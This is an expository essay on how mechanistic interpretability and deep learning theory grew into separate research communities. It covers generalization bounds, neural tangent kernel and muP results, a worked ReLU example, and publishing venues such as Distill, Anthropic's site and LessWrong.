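# Why mechanistic interpretability and deep learning theory became separate research communities

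## What mechanistic interpretability and deep learning theory each study

Mechanistic interpretability and deep learning theory both study artificial neural networks, the kind of program behind chatbots and image recognition. Mechanistic interpretability starts with a trained network and tries to find the internal parts and computations that produce its behaviour. Deep learning theory uses mathematics to prove or predict what networks can represent, how training changes them and why they work on new data. Researchers in the two fields have largely published in different places, had different funders and read different papers.

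### Networks and training

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers. Its smallest working part is the neuron, or unit, which *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (Petersen and Zech, 2024) writes as ν(x) = σ(w·x + b). The unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, adds another number called the bias, and passes the total through a fixed function σ. The most common σ is ReLU, which returns its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. Units are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs to the next.

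The network's parameters are its weights and biases, which stay the same for every input. Activations are the values its units output for a particular input, so they differ from one sentence or picture to the next.

Training sets the network's parameters. In the standard case, a developer collects examples with known answers and chooses a loss function, which measures how far the network's output is from the right answer. The average loss over the examples is called the empirical risk. Gradient descent repeatedly calculates which small change to each parameter would lower this average and adjusts all the parameters accordingly.

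### Features and circuits

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review with contributors from AI companies and universities, describes a neural network's parameters as holding learned algorithms. The network turns an input into an output by transforming its activations step by step, and different parts handle different steps. Developers design the training, but they don't write these steps and almost never know what they are. To find out, a researcher splits the network into parts, guesses what each part does, and tests the guess. By the review's standard, understanding a mechanism should let a person predict what the network will do, even on arbitrary inputs, or do something else useful, such as control the network better.

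Mechanistic interpretability researchers hope to find features and circuits. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes early findings that the first layers of some image networks detected edges, and that single neurons in some text networks tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. A circuit is a set of connected parts of the network that together carry out an identifiable computation.

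There is no agreement on what a feature is made of. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four meanings in use:

- a single neuron;
- a direction, meaning a fixed weighted mix of many neurons' activations;
- an entry in the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite activations as a combination of a few directions from a large set;
- a node in a circuit.

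The neuron was the natural first candidate for the basic unit of representation, but a single neuron often responds to unrelated things. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, give the example of one neuron that responds to images of both cats and cars. A leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by representing them as overlapping directions. Bereska and Gavves define features as units of representation that do not decompose into simpler independent factors. This definition does not refer to neurons, and it allows for features that no human could name.

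### Theory's three questions

In *Lecture Notes on Linear Neural Networks*, Cohen and Razin (2024) name three fundamental questions for theory: expressiveness, optimization and generalization. Petersen and Zech organize their textbook around the same three.

Expressiveness concerns what a network of reasonable size can represent. Theorems from the 1980s show that a network with one hidden layer (a layer between input and output) can approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded region to any desired accuracy, given enough units. DeVore, Hanin and Petrova (2020), in *Neural Network Approximation*, doubt that this explains much, because polynomials and splines can do it too. A better explanation would cover how many units a network needs to reach a given accuracy, and whether older methods would need more parameters to reach it.

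Optimization theory is about which solutions training finds. Gradient descent has good guarantees when the loss is convex, shaped like a single bowl. A neural network's loss is typically not convex, so gradient descent could in principle stall at a poor solution. In practice it usually finds a useful one, and theorists want to know why.

Generalization is measured by the risk, the average loss on new examples from the same source as the training data. Classical bounds on the gap between risk and empirical risk grow with the complexity of the network, roughly its number of parameters, and shrink with the number of training examples. Many successful networks have more parameters than training examples, and Petersen and Zech write that the classical estimates are void for these networks.

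The questions fit together in one sum. Let f̂ be the trained network, F the set of functions that the architecture can represent, f* the ideal predictor and R the risk. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory, writes the shortfall of the trained network as

R(f̂) − R(f*) = [R(f̂) − inf R over F] + [inf R over F − R(f*)],

where "inf R over F" is the lowest risk that any function in F can approach. The bracket on the right is the approximation error, the part that no amount of training could remove. The bracket on the left splits further, into an error from imperfect optimization and an error from having only a finite sample.

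Every term in this sum depends only on what a network outputs, so two networks that compute the same outputs in different ways have the same risk. Zhao accordingly counts interpretability among the newer topics that do not reduce to the three classical questions. Shared terms can hide this difference between the fields. For example, Zhao uses "learned features" for whatever numbers a layer computes, whether or not they mean anything to a person.

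Researchers in several traditions work on these problems. Learning theory studies when a rule learned from a finite sample will also work on new data. Approximation theory studies how closely a network of a given size can match a target function. Tropical geometry, the geometry of functions built from maximum and addition, describes ReLU networks exactly. Researchers in a physics-style tradition look for equations that predict how coarse quantities, such as the loss, change during training in the average case. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) propose the name "learning mechanics" for the theory they see emerging from this tradition.

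### One small network

Two units are enough to show how differently these researchers look at the same thing. Take

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1).

When x is below 0, both units output 0, and so does the network. Between 0 and 1, only ReLU(x) is active, so f(x) = x. Above 1, the output is x − (x − 1) = 1. The graph is a ramp with a flat section on each side. The network has seven parameters: two input weights, two biases, two output weights and an output bias.

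An approximation theorist asks how many units a network needs to produce a given function. DeVore, Hanin and Petrova show that one hidden layer of W ReLU units gives at most W breakpoints, the places where the slope changes. The ramp has breakpoints at 0 and 1, so producing it takes two units. For a curved target, the number of units depends on the accuracy wanted. Zhao works through an example with units that jump from 0 to 1 instead of ReLUs. If the target is defined on the interval from 0 to 1 and its slope never exceeds 1 in size, about 100 of these units keep the error within 0.01 everywhere.

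Adding layers can greatly reduce the number of units a network needs. With different weights, the same two units compute 2ReLU(x) − 4ReLU(x − ½), a tent function that rises to 1 and falls back to 0 over that interval. Stacking ten copies of this layer, each taking the previous one's output as its input, produces a sawtooth with 512 teeth from only 20 units. A network with a single hidden layer would need at least 1,023 units to produce the same sawtooth, one for each breakpoint.

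A learning theorist treats the formula as unknown and asks how well someone could recover the ramp from n examples. Suppose the values of x are drawn uniformly at random between −1 and 2. If none of them lands above 1, the single unit ReLU(x) fits every example. Its empirical risk is then 0, but its risk, the average squared error over the whole range, is 1/9, because ReLU(x) keeps rising after x = 1, where the ramp becomes flat. The chance of drawing such a sample is (2/3)ⁿ, which is about 30% for three examples and under 2% for ten. Many theorems in learning theory bound this gap for a whole class of functions. They show that, given n examples, the risk exceeds the empirical risk by no more than some amount, except with some small probability.

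Gradient descent can fail even when the network is large enough and the sample is good. Suppose the ReLU(x − 1) unit starts training with weights that make it output 0 on every example. No small change to those weights alters the loss, so gradient descent doesn't update them, and the network is left with one breakpoint.

In tropical geometry, addition means taking the maximum of two numbers, multiplication means adding them, and division means subtracting one from the other. ReLU(x) is then the tropical sum of 0 and x, and the ramp, max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1), is a tropical fraction. The ramp bends where the two terms inside a maximum are equal, at x = 0 and x = 1. Zhang, Naitzat and Lim (2018) proved in *Tropical Geometry of Deep Neural Networks* that ReLU networks with integer weights represent exactly the tropical rational maps, which are the functions that can be written as tropical fractions.

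Someone from the physics tradition would probably find two units too few to be interesting. With thousands of units and random starting weights, they could study how fast the loss falls, how the breakpoints shift collectively, and how both depend on the size of the training step. Simon and colleagues describe the aim as coarse aggregate statistics, for which it hardly matters which unit makes which bend.

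An interpretability researcher wants to know what the unit ReLU(x − 1) does in the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1). The researcher might guess that it stops the output from rising once x reaches 1, and can test this by switching the unit off. At x = 3 the output changes from 1 to 3, while at x = 0.5 it stays the same, as the guess predicts. The unit's activation is the amount by which the input exceeds 1, so the researcher may call it a feature. The two units and the subtraction that joins them form a very small circuit.

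Now compare a different network:

g(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) + ReLU(−x).

This network computes the same ramp. An approximation theorist again counts two units, and a learning theorist finds the same risk on any data. But the mechanism is different. The output starts at 1, ReLU(1 − x) pulls it down as x falls below 1, and ReLU(−x) stops the fall at 0, so no unit stops a rise. A theorist of training might care which of the two networks gradient descent reaches, and an interpretability researcher needs a different explanation for each.

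The example is an easy one because the target has a formula. Simon and colleagues point out that functions with human meaning, such as the one that tells dogs from cats by their pixel values, are hard to describe mathematically. They regard interpretability as still largely qualitative, relying more on human judgement than on compact laws, and think this is natural given what it studies. They also concede that learning mechanics will be too low-level to answer questions about meaning on its own.

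### What counts as separation

Researchers who ask different questions can still belong to the same community. Approximation theorists and learning theorists, for example, share textbooks. Separation shows in whom researchers cite, where they publish, who funds their work, and where newcomers train. Any one of these signs can mislead on its own, since two groups may present at the same conference and never read each other's papers.

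Two textbooks treat interpretability differently. Petersen and Zech list it among the topics their book does not cover and refer the reader to other sources. Zhao gives it a full chapter, which includes superposition and sparse autoencoders. Two books are too few to establish a pattern, but a student who learned the subject from one would have a different idea of what it includes than a student who learned it from the other.

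Deep learning theory consists of several communities. Simon and colleagues describe a statistical one, for which the Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing has been an important base, and a physics one that gathers at places such as the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics and the Les Houches summer school. They also list information-theoretic and neuroscience perspectives, and work based on singular learning theory, Sumio Watanabe's theory of Bayesian learning for models in which many parameter settings give the same function (as happens with the ramp). The work based on Watanabe's theory grew out of the interpretability community, so theory and interpretability overlap. Interpretability also has mixed origins. Barez and colleagues write that early studies of vision and language networks were often seen as separate lines of research and converged under one name only later.

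Interpretability and theory may never have been a single field. Interpretability came largely out of research on vision and language, and theory out of mathematics, statistics and physics, so the two may simply have started apart. One sign of a shared origin is a 1969 study by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of which functions certain simple networks can and cannot represent. Barez and colleagues include it in their history of interpretability, and Simon and colleagues put the same question, about expressiveness, at the start of deep learning theory. But Barez and colleagues also say that much early work belongs to the history of mechanistic interpretability only from today's perspective, and a history written afterwards does not show that the people in it worked together.

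## Theory's trouble with generalization and learned features, 2016 to 2020

In 2016, learning theory had little to offer someone who wanted to know what a network had learned. It mainly produced generalization bounds, which are guarantees about how often a network will be wrong on new data. Even a good bound would not have explained how the network worked. Later work, mostly by theorists, showed that the bounds also failed to give useful guarantees about error.

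### What a bound guarantees

A typical generalization bound has the form

test error ≤ training error + √(C/n),

where n is the number of training examples and C measures the complexity of the class of functions that the network could have learned. Real bounds have extra constants and logarithms, and they hold except with some small probability.

The usual argument for such a bound is uniform convergence. With enough examples, training error is close to test error for every function in the class at once, and therefore for whichever function training picks. A richer class contains more functions that could fit the sample by luck, so the argument requires more examples.

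If C is one million, roughly the parameter count of a small image network, and n is 50,000, the number of training images in the CIFAR-10 benchmark, then the second term is √20, or about 4.5. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound guarantees nothing, and theorists call it vacuous. It would take a million images to bring the term down to 1 and 100 million to bring it to 0.1.

A bound may be vacuous only because the parameter count is a poor choice of C, even when the network generalizes well. Theorists had long known about the gap, and *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) cites work on it from 1996 and 2014. The natural plan was to find a better measure, under which trained networks would count as simple.

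### Random labels

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) made that plan look much harder. The researchers trained standard image classifiers on real data and then on a copy with every label replaced by a random one, so a photo of a frog might be labeled "truck". The copy has no pattern linking images to labels, so a network can fit it only by memorizing. The researchers expected training to fail or at least slow down a lot.

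It did neither. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing is right 10% of the time. These are the results without explicit regularization, meaning without added devices such as weight decay, which penalizes large weights:

| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
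| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

On ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels. Its test accuracy was 0.11%, about the same as guessing. Zhang and colleagues did not retune any training settings for the random labels. On CIFAR-10, they also replaced the pixels with noise, and the networks still fitted the training data.

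The two small Inception runs on CIFAR-10 use the same architecture, images and training algorithm. The gap between training and test accuracy is about 14 percentage points with true labels and 90 with random ones. If C depends only on the architecture and the algorithm, the bound is the same for both runs. It must be at least 0.9 to hold for the random labels, so it is too loose to be useful for the true ones.

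Rademacher complexity, a standard choice for C, comes close to describing the experiment itself. It is the average, over random labels σᵢ of +1 or −1, of the best match that any function h in the class can achieve:

E[ max over h of (1/n) Σ σᵢh(xᵢ) ].

A class of models that can fit any labels has a Rademacher complexity of about 1, the maximum. Uniform stability, which measures how much a trained network can change when one training example changes, fails to explain generalization because it does not depend on the labels.

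Regularization didn't explain the results either. With weight decay and dropout (randomly switching units off during training), the ImageNet network still fitted 91.18% of the random labels, and networks trained without either still generalized on real data. Memorization also doesn't require an especially large network. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n points in d dimensions. The proof places the points along a line and puts one bend before each, so that the change in slope at each bend can bring the function to the next label. This is the same construction as the ramp network, with n bends instead of two. For CIFAR-10 it requires a little over 100,000 weights, less than a tenth as many as any network in the table.

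The experiment also suggests that training can reach more than a small, simple part of the class, and *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why. If the functions training can reach formed a simple class, training error and test error would have to be close. Test error on random labels is bound to be high, so training error would have been high too, but it was almost zero.

Zhang and colleagues wrote in their introduction that explaining why some networks generalize would also help make them more interpretable. Their experiment suggests why, since its two Inception networks differ only in what training put into their weights. An interpretability researcher would want to examine that difference, and the classical bounds had no term for it.

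### The limits of uniform convergence

Theorists responded with bounds that do depend on the trained weights, for example on how far the weights have moved from their starting values. Such bounds can at least differ between a network that has memorized its data and one that has learned something. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested two of these bounds on five-layer networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. As the number of training examples m grew, test error fell roughly as m^−0.43, while the bounds rose at least as fast as m^0.68. Both bounds multiply a measure of how far the weights have moved by a measure of how much the layers can stretch their inputs, then divide by √m. Both measures grow when there is more data to fit, and their product grows faster than √m. These runs updated the weights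 after every example, and the bounds behaved better with larger batches.

Nagarajan and Kolter proved that in some settings no choice of quantities in the bound would work, and their simplest case uses only a linear classifier. Each input has a signal part, 2yu, and a noise part. Here y is the label, +1 or −1, and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√m, where m is the number of training examples. The noise part is a random Gaussian vector with an average squared length of 32, in far more dimensions than there are examples. The classifier's weights start at zero, and gradient descent takes one step for each example. The signal weights end up as 2mu, and the noise weights as the sum of all the training noise vectors, each multiplied by its label.

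On a new example, the signal contributes 2mu · 2yu = 4y to the output, which always has the right sign. The noise contributes almost nothing, because a new random vector in so many dimensions is nearly perpendicular to those in the training set, so test error is close to zero. On a training example, the noise adds about 32y, because the weights include that example's noise vector. Reversing the noise in every training example, while keeping the signal and the label, changes the output to about 4y − 32y = −28y, and the classifier gets every example wrong.

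Gaussian noise is symmetric, so the reversed dataset is as likely as the original. Uniform convergence lets a theorist exclude a small fraction of unlucky datasets, but the excluded datasets must be the same for every classifier, and here each classifier has its own bad dataset. The best possible uniform convergence bound is therefore close to 1, even if the class contains only classifiers that the algorithm produces and that have almost no test error.

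They found the same behaviour in a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to tell apart points on two spheres of radius 1 and 1.1. The network misclassified every point in a dataset made by moving each training point to the other sphere and swapping its label, even though its error on fresh points was low and falling.

Nagarajan and Kolter's result concerns uniform convergence as a method of proof, and it covers only two-sided bounds, the kind that existing techniques produce. They say that uniform convergence may still work for networks trained with weight decay. They also conjectured that inside a trained deep network is a simple rule that handles most cases, combined with meaningless traces of its particular training set. Three years later, *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* still found no satisfactory explanation of why networks generalize.

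### A solvable limit without learned features

Optimization theory had more success. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, found a limit in which the training of a deep network follows a simple equation. Let θ stand for all the parameters and θ₀ for their starting values. If the parameters move only a little, the output is approximately

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀),

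where ∇f(x; θ₀) lists how strongly the output on x responds to each parameter at the start. This is a linear model in θ. Gradient descent with very small steps on the loss ½Σ(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² then changes the output on any input x at the rate

df(x)/dt = −Σ K(x, xᵢ)(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ), with K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀).

K, the neural tangent kernel, measures how much a training step on x′ also changes the output on x. Jacot and colleagues proved that in the limit of infinitely wide hidden layers, K is given by a fixed formula and stays constant throughout training. If K is also positive definite, meaning that any pattern of errors on the training set leads to some change in the outputs, gradient descent in this limit reaches the lowest possible training loss without getting stuck at a higher one.

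The limitation comes from the term ∇f(x; θ₀), which depends on the random starting weights and not on the training data. The features are therefore fixed before training begins, and training can only change how they are weighted.

A network with one hidden layer of N units shows where this comes from. Let

f(x) = (1/√N) Σ vᵢφ(uᵢx),

where φ is the activation function and the weights uᵢ and vᵢ start at random values of about size 1. The factor 1/√N keeps the starting output at a reasonable size. It also shrinks the gradient, so one training step changes each uᵢ, and with it each unit's activation, by only about 1/√N. With a million units, that is one part in a thousand. The output still changes by a normal amount, because N small changes push it in the same direction: N × 1/√N × 1/√N = 1. A very wide network can therefore fit its data while every unit goes on responding almost exactly as it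 did before training. An interpretability researcher who opened it up would find random features.

Large width isn't the only route to this "lazy" training. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018) showed that almost any model can train this way if its output starts near zero and is multiplied by a large enough constant. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment from this line of work in which a network with just 200 hidden units learns to imitate one with three. The loss falls whether the multiplier is small or large. With a small multiplier, the units' weights grow and line up with the three directions that the target network uses, while with a large one they barely move.

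### Scaling the output by 1/N

If we replace 1/√N with 1/N and make the learning rate N times larger, the units learn, even though the architecture and the functions it can represent stay the same. The gradient for each uᵢ is about 1/N, and the larger learning rate cancels that factor, so each activation changes by about 1, however wide the network is. The output still changes by N × 1/N × 1 = 1.

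Mei, Montanari and Nguyen (2018), in *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks*, worked out what training looks like with this scaling. The order of the units makes no difference to the output, so the network's risk depends only on ρ, the distribution of the units' parameters. They compare the units to particles in a gas. One force pulls each unit towards parameters θ that make its output match the target, and another pushes apart units that do the same job. In the limit of many units and small steps, the distribution follows

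∂ρ/∂t = 2ξ(t) ∇·(ρ∇Ψ), with Ψ(θ; ρ) = V(θ) + ∫U(θ, θ′)ρ(dθ′),

where ξ sets the step size, V is the pull of the target and U is the interaction between two units.

In one test, 800 units learned to separate two clouds of points with the same centre but different spreads, a task that depends on each point's distance from the centre. The equation closely predicted how the sizes of the units' weights changed during training. Mei and colleagues say that their examples are not realistic, and their equation covers only two-layer networks. The equation does allow units to learn, but it describes the whole population of units rather than what particular units do, which is what a researcher looking for a circuit wants to know.

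Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, extended the analysis to deep networks with Tensor Programs, a method for computing infinite-width limits mechanically. They considered every way of scaling each layer's initial weights and learning rate by a power of the width. With some choices, the network's values diverge as the width grows, and with others, training doesn't change its output. They proved that with each remaining choice, either training changes the last hidden layer's activations by an amount that doesn't vanish in the limit, or the network trains with a fixed kernel, but not both. The default settings of common software give a fixed kernel in the limit, although finite-width networks still learn features with them.

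Yang and Hu called this lack of feature learning "a fatal weakness" of the tangent kernel as a model of neural networks in practice. They illustrated it with Word2Vec, a method that learns a vector for each word from text. The vectors for American cities and states were essentially random in the kernel limit but separated into two groups in the feature-learning limit.

Yang and Hu's definition of "feature learning" is weaker than an interpretability researcher might expect. It requires only that a network's activations change during training, even if they are meaningless both before and after.

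### Tuning a small network to train a large one

Yang and Hu singled out one of the choices that allow feature learning, which they named the maximal update parameterization, or μP. Under μP, every layer learns as much as it can without diverging. For a plain network of width n trained by gradient descent, the first layer's learning rate grows in proportion to n, the middle layers' rate stays fixed, and the last layer's rate shrinks as 1/n. The last layer also starts with smaller weights than usual.

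μP made it cheaper to set hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, which developers must choose before training starts. Trying many values on a large model is too expensive. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) showed that as the width of a simple image network went from 256 to 8,192, the best learning rate shifted by roughly a factor of ten under the usual scaling but stayed the same under μP. A developer can therefore tune a small model and copy the settings to a large one. A model with 6.7 billion parameters, using settings copied from one with 40 million, beat the published results of the GPT-3 model of that size, and the tuning cost 7% as much as the training run. Weight decay and dropout settings did not transfer.

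μP is the clearest case from this period of theory changing how people train networks, though the theory explains less of its success than one might think. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) gave the first proof that the best learning rate carries over from narrow networks to wider ones, but only for networks without nonlinear units. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (Kalra and Barkeshli, 2026) found that with AdamW, an optimizer widely used for language models, nearly all of μP's advantage over standard scaling came from a higher learning rate in the embedding layer, which turns words into vectors. If that holds widely, μP's practical success is weaker evidence for the full theory. *Tensor Programs V* had also reported that settings carry over to longer training runs, but *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules,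 Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) found that they need adjusting.

μP determines how much a network's features change during training, but not what they become.

### The case against classical theory on the forums

Jesse Hoogland made the best-known case against this body of work from the AI safety side in *The Shallow Reality of 'Deep Learning Theory'*, a sequence of posts on the forum LessWrong. Hoogland argues that classical theory starts from the wrong assumptions and aims at the wrong goals. In Hoogland's view, universal approximation theorems are too general because they put no limit on the number of units, while proofs that depth helps are too specific because they rely on contrived targets (the sawtooth with 512 teeth is a fair example). On generalization, Hoogland rejects uniform convergence and argues that the structure inside a class matters, not the complexity of the class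 as a whole. Hoogland is a little less critical of optimization theory but dismisses the tangent kernel.

Hoogland wanted theorists to spend less effort on bounds and more on explaining what people observe in real networks. Hoogland said one aim was to keep other alignment researchers from wasting their time on the classical material. Hoogland proposed singular learning theory as the alternative and expected it to become the language of mechanistic interpretability too.

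Theorists had already published much of this criticism. Nagarajan and Kolter had made the argument against uniform convergence, and Yang and Hu had identified the main fault of the tangent kernel. Hoogland worked largely from lecture notes and textbooks and described the content as what a typical course on deep learning theory teaches. The sequence is a good critique of such a course but is less fair to the research. Hoogland also wrote that learning theory had yet to show signs of practical use, which is hard to reconcile with hyperparameter transfer unless infinite-width analysis doesn't count as learning theory.

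Some theorists share part of the complaint. *The uneasy relationship between deep learning and (classical) statistics*, an essay on the blog Windows on Theory, argues that training a network is more like teaching a student a skill than fitting a curve. A student who practises calculus builds up internal representations that help with other problems, and measuring error on one task doesn't capture them. The essay criticizes only textbook statistics, and says that many statisticians have moved on. Simon and colleagues accept that networks perform better than classical theory can guarantee or explain, but they still consider classical theory's questions important and think that a close study of training will answer them.

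A reader commenting on Hoogland's sequence argued that a theory of deep learning should be judged by whether it predicts non-trivial properties of real networks, and that singular learning theory had so far done worse at this than the tangent kernel Hoogland derided. The same objection would apply to much of the work in this area. Forum posts dismissing theory in April 2026 drew enough objections that their author partly retracted the criticism.

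Another commenter objected that LessWrong's readers could not judge the technical claims. The commenter said Hoogland should submit a paper to a journal with open reviews, where mathematicians in the field would be glad to criticize it in detail. Hoogland replied that a more technical and diplomatic version was planned after this first pass.

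## How interpretability built its own places to publish, 2020 to 2023

A commenter told Hoogland to submit to a journal, which few LessWrong authors did. Interpretability researchers also posted much of their work on LessWrong, although their field took its name from articles in a peer-reviewed journal.

### A name for circuit analysis

In *Mechanistic?*, a history of the term, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) describe a time when machine learning mostly meant image classification and interpretability mostly meant saliency maps. A saliency map marks the pixels that most affected a network's answer. Researchers typically make one by calculating how much a slight change to each pixel would affect the network's score for a label such as "dog". At best, the map shows where the evidence was in the picture, but not what the network did with it.

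By 2020 many researchers doubted that existing interpretability methods explained what networks had learned. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite seven critical papers from 2016 onwards. In one of them, Adebayo and colleagues tested methods meant to map which parts of an input most affect a network's output. When they replaced the network's trained weights with random numbers, some methods still produced much the same map, so those maps couldn't explain what the network had learned.

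Chris Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish the analysis of circuits from other interpretability work. In posts that Saphra and Wiegreffe quote, Olah remembers a walk with a senior colleague at Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, whose dislike of saliency maps had grown into the view that "all interpretability is bullshit". Olah wanted such people to see that circuits were different and give them a second look. After moving to OpenAI, Olah used the term for the interpretability team's goal of understanding how a network's weights map to algorithms. Olah's account of the name doesn't mention deep learning theory.

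### Distill, a journal for interactive articles

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) opened the Circuits series that March with *Zoom In*. They claimed that features are the basic units of neural networks and correspond to directions, that weights connect features into circuits, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks. They called these claims speculative and compared them with three that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, the third of which turned out to be badly wrong.

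Much of their evidence was visual. To show that certain units in the image network InceptionV1 detect curves, they generated images that made the units respond strongly and collected photographs that did the same. When they rotated the photographs, the response moved to the unit for the next orientation. They also worked out a curve-detecting algorithm from the weights, then rebuilt it by setting every weight by hand. The rebuilt version behaved much like the original.

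Distill, the online journal that published the series, let authors put interactive graphics in their articles. According to the Wikipedia entry *Distill (journal)*, Google, OpenAI, DeepMind and Y Combinator Research founded it in 2017. It was peer-reviewed and indexed in the engineering database Ei Compendex. Two of its three editors-in-chief, Olah and Shan Carter, co-wrote *Zoom In*.

The Circuits series was looser than an ordinary journal article. It collected short invited pieces and critical commentary, and anyone could join the project's Slack channel, which had more than 300 members by mid-2020. In *Thread*, the front page of the series, Cammarata, Carter and colleagues (2020) describe it as a living document that may gain authors over time and ask readers to report mistakes on the code-sharing site GitHub.

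Olah and colleagues also needed readers to accept an unfamiliar standard of evidence. They wrote that interpretability had no agreed way to judge research. Some people with a deep learning background wanted benchmarks, while some from human-computer interaction wanted user studies. Olah and colleagues preferred to follow natural science and make claims about a particular network that an experiment could prove wrong. For example, someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change after an edit to its weights. They noted that some researchers in the field worried about seeming too qualitative, and replied that the discovery of cells was also a qualitative result. A forum post, also titled *Zoom In*, announced the article and connected it with Olah's belief that machine learning should seek understanding first, as the natural sciences do.

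Distill stopped regular publication in July 2021, and its closing notice gave burnout among its volunteer editors as one reason (Distill, 2021). The editors had spent more than 50 hours improving some early articles, and then had to accept or reject work they had helped to shape. Critics also objected to the number of articles by the editors. Three years earlier, Distill (2018) had described the conflicts of interest from social ties in a small community and the need to bring in independent editors.

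The editors also no longer believed in the idea behind the journal, that journal publication would get institutions to take unusual formats seriously. They concluded that open-minded institutions did so anyway and that conservative ones did not change. They now thought most authors would do better to self-publish.

The editors acknowledged in the notice that peer review can catch errors, give junior researchers feedback, and push groups at different institutions "to engage with each other's criticism". But they thought informal review was often quicker and more useful, because authors are motivated to arrange it promptly and reviewers want to help someone they know. A weakness of relying on acquaintances is that few interpretability researchers would have thought to ask an approximation theorist for a review.

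### Anthropic's own site

Some of the Circuits researchers moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In December 2021, according to Saphra and Wiegreffe's timeline, these researchers started the Transformer Circuits Thread on their own website. They switched from studying image networks to studying transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. They described their aim as reverse engineering transformers, much as a programmer might turn a compiled program back into readable source code.

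Without a journal, Anthropic's interpretability team could publish in whatever form they liked. They released their first paper, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, with a set of YouTube videos that went into more detail. In a comment on *Transformer Circuits*, a forum post about the release, one of the team said a second paper was coming, about a sudden improvement during training that they called the induction bump. That paper came out in March 2022. Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the first paper, left Anthropic and later recorded a three-hour commentary on it, *A Walkthrough of A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, which he found much easier to make than a paper.

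The team could also correct mistakes in place. It later found a bug that affected one diagram in the first paper, which showed how strongly pairs of attention heads (the parts of a transformer that move information between words) work together. The measure was the size of a product of matrices, specifically its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. To save time, the code had changed the order of the product. That is safe for some quantities but not for this one. If

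A = [1 0; 0 0] and B = [0 1; 0 0],

where the semicolon separates the rows, then AB has size 1 and BA has size 0. The corrected diagram showed more heads working together than the paper had reported, and the team posted it beside the original with an explanation. Reviewers would probably have missed the bug, because it was in a software library and not in the text.

Outside researchers could comment on the Anthropic team's papers, and the team sometimes published their comments and replications alongside the papers. But nobody outside Anthropic could reject a paper or require it to cite earlier work.

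### Forums, chat groups and closed workshops

Until mid-2023, according to Saphra and Wiegreffe, researchers shared most work on mechanistic interpretability through blogs, forums, Discord and Slack groups, and invitation-only workshops. They rarely submitted it to academic venues or even posted it on arXiv, where machine learning researchers put papers before peer review.

The main forums were LessWrong and its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. An author could post a half-finished result there and get detailed comments quickly. The drawbacks fell mostly on outsiders, who couldn't find Slack conversations through a literature search. Forum authors also had no reviewers to point them to related work. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that many people in NLP interpretability, an older academic field that studies the internals of language models, didn't know that the new community existed.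 The new community may in turn have taken their absence from the forums as a lack of interest. Deep learning theorists worked further from the subject, so they probably knew even less about the new community.

The Alignment Forum also restricts who can join. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, reports that new members must gain "significant trust" from existing ones. Writing a lot of very good alignment posts on LessWrong can earn that trust, but working on alignment professionally is not enough. A learning theorist with twenty years of journal papers would therefore still have to earn it, for example by posting on LessWrong. Anyone can read the forum, so a theorist could follow the discussion but would find it harder to take part.

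### Reasons for staying out of academic venues

One reason was that conferences were slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organization Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is like three years anywhere else. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that someone who expects human-level AI within two years may feel there is no time for writing. Conference reviewers are also unpaid and overworked, and some use ChatGPT to do the job.

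This better explains why people skipped conferences than why they skipped arXiv, where a paper can appear without peer review. Researchers across machine learning already relied on preprints to avoid the same delays. But a preprint still has to look like a research paper, and forum users disagreed about how much work that took.

Some people also feared that interpretability would help companies build more powerful AI before anyone knew how to make it safe. Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan discussed this fear in a 2023 forum post. In a comment under a related post, *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, Chan recalled that they wrote their post partly in response to H3, a new design for language models. People in AI safety were concerned that H3 had come out of interpretability research.

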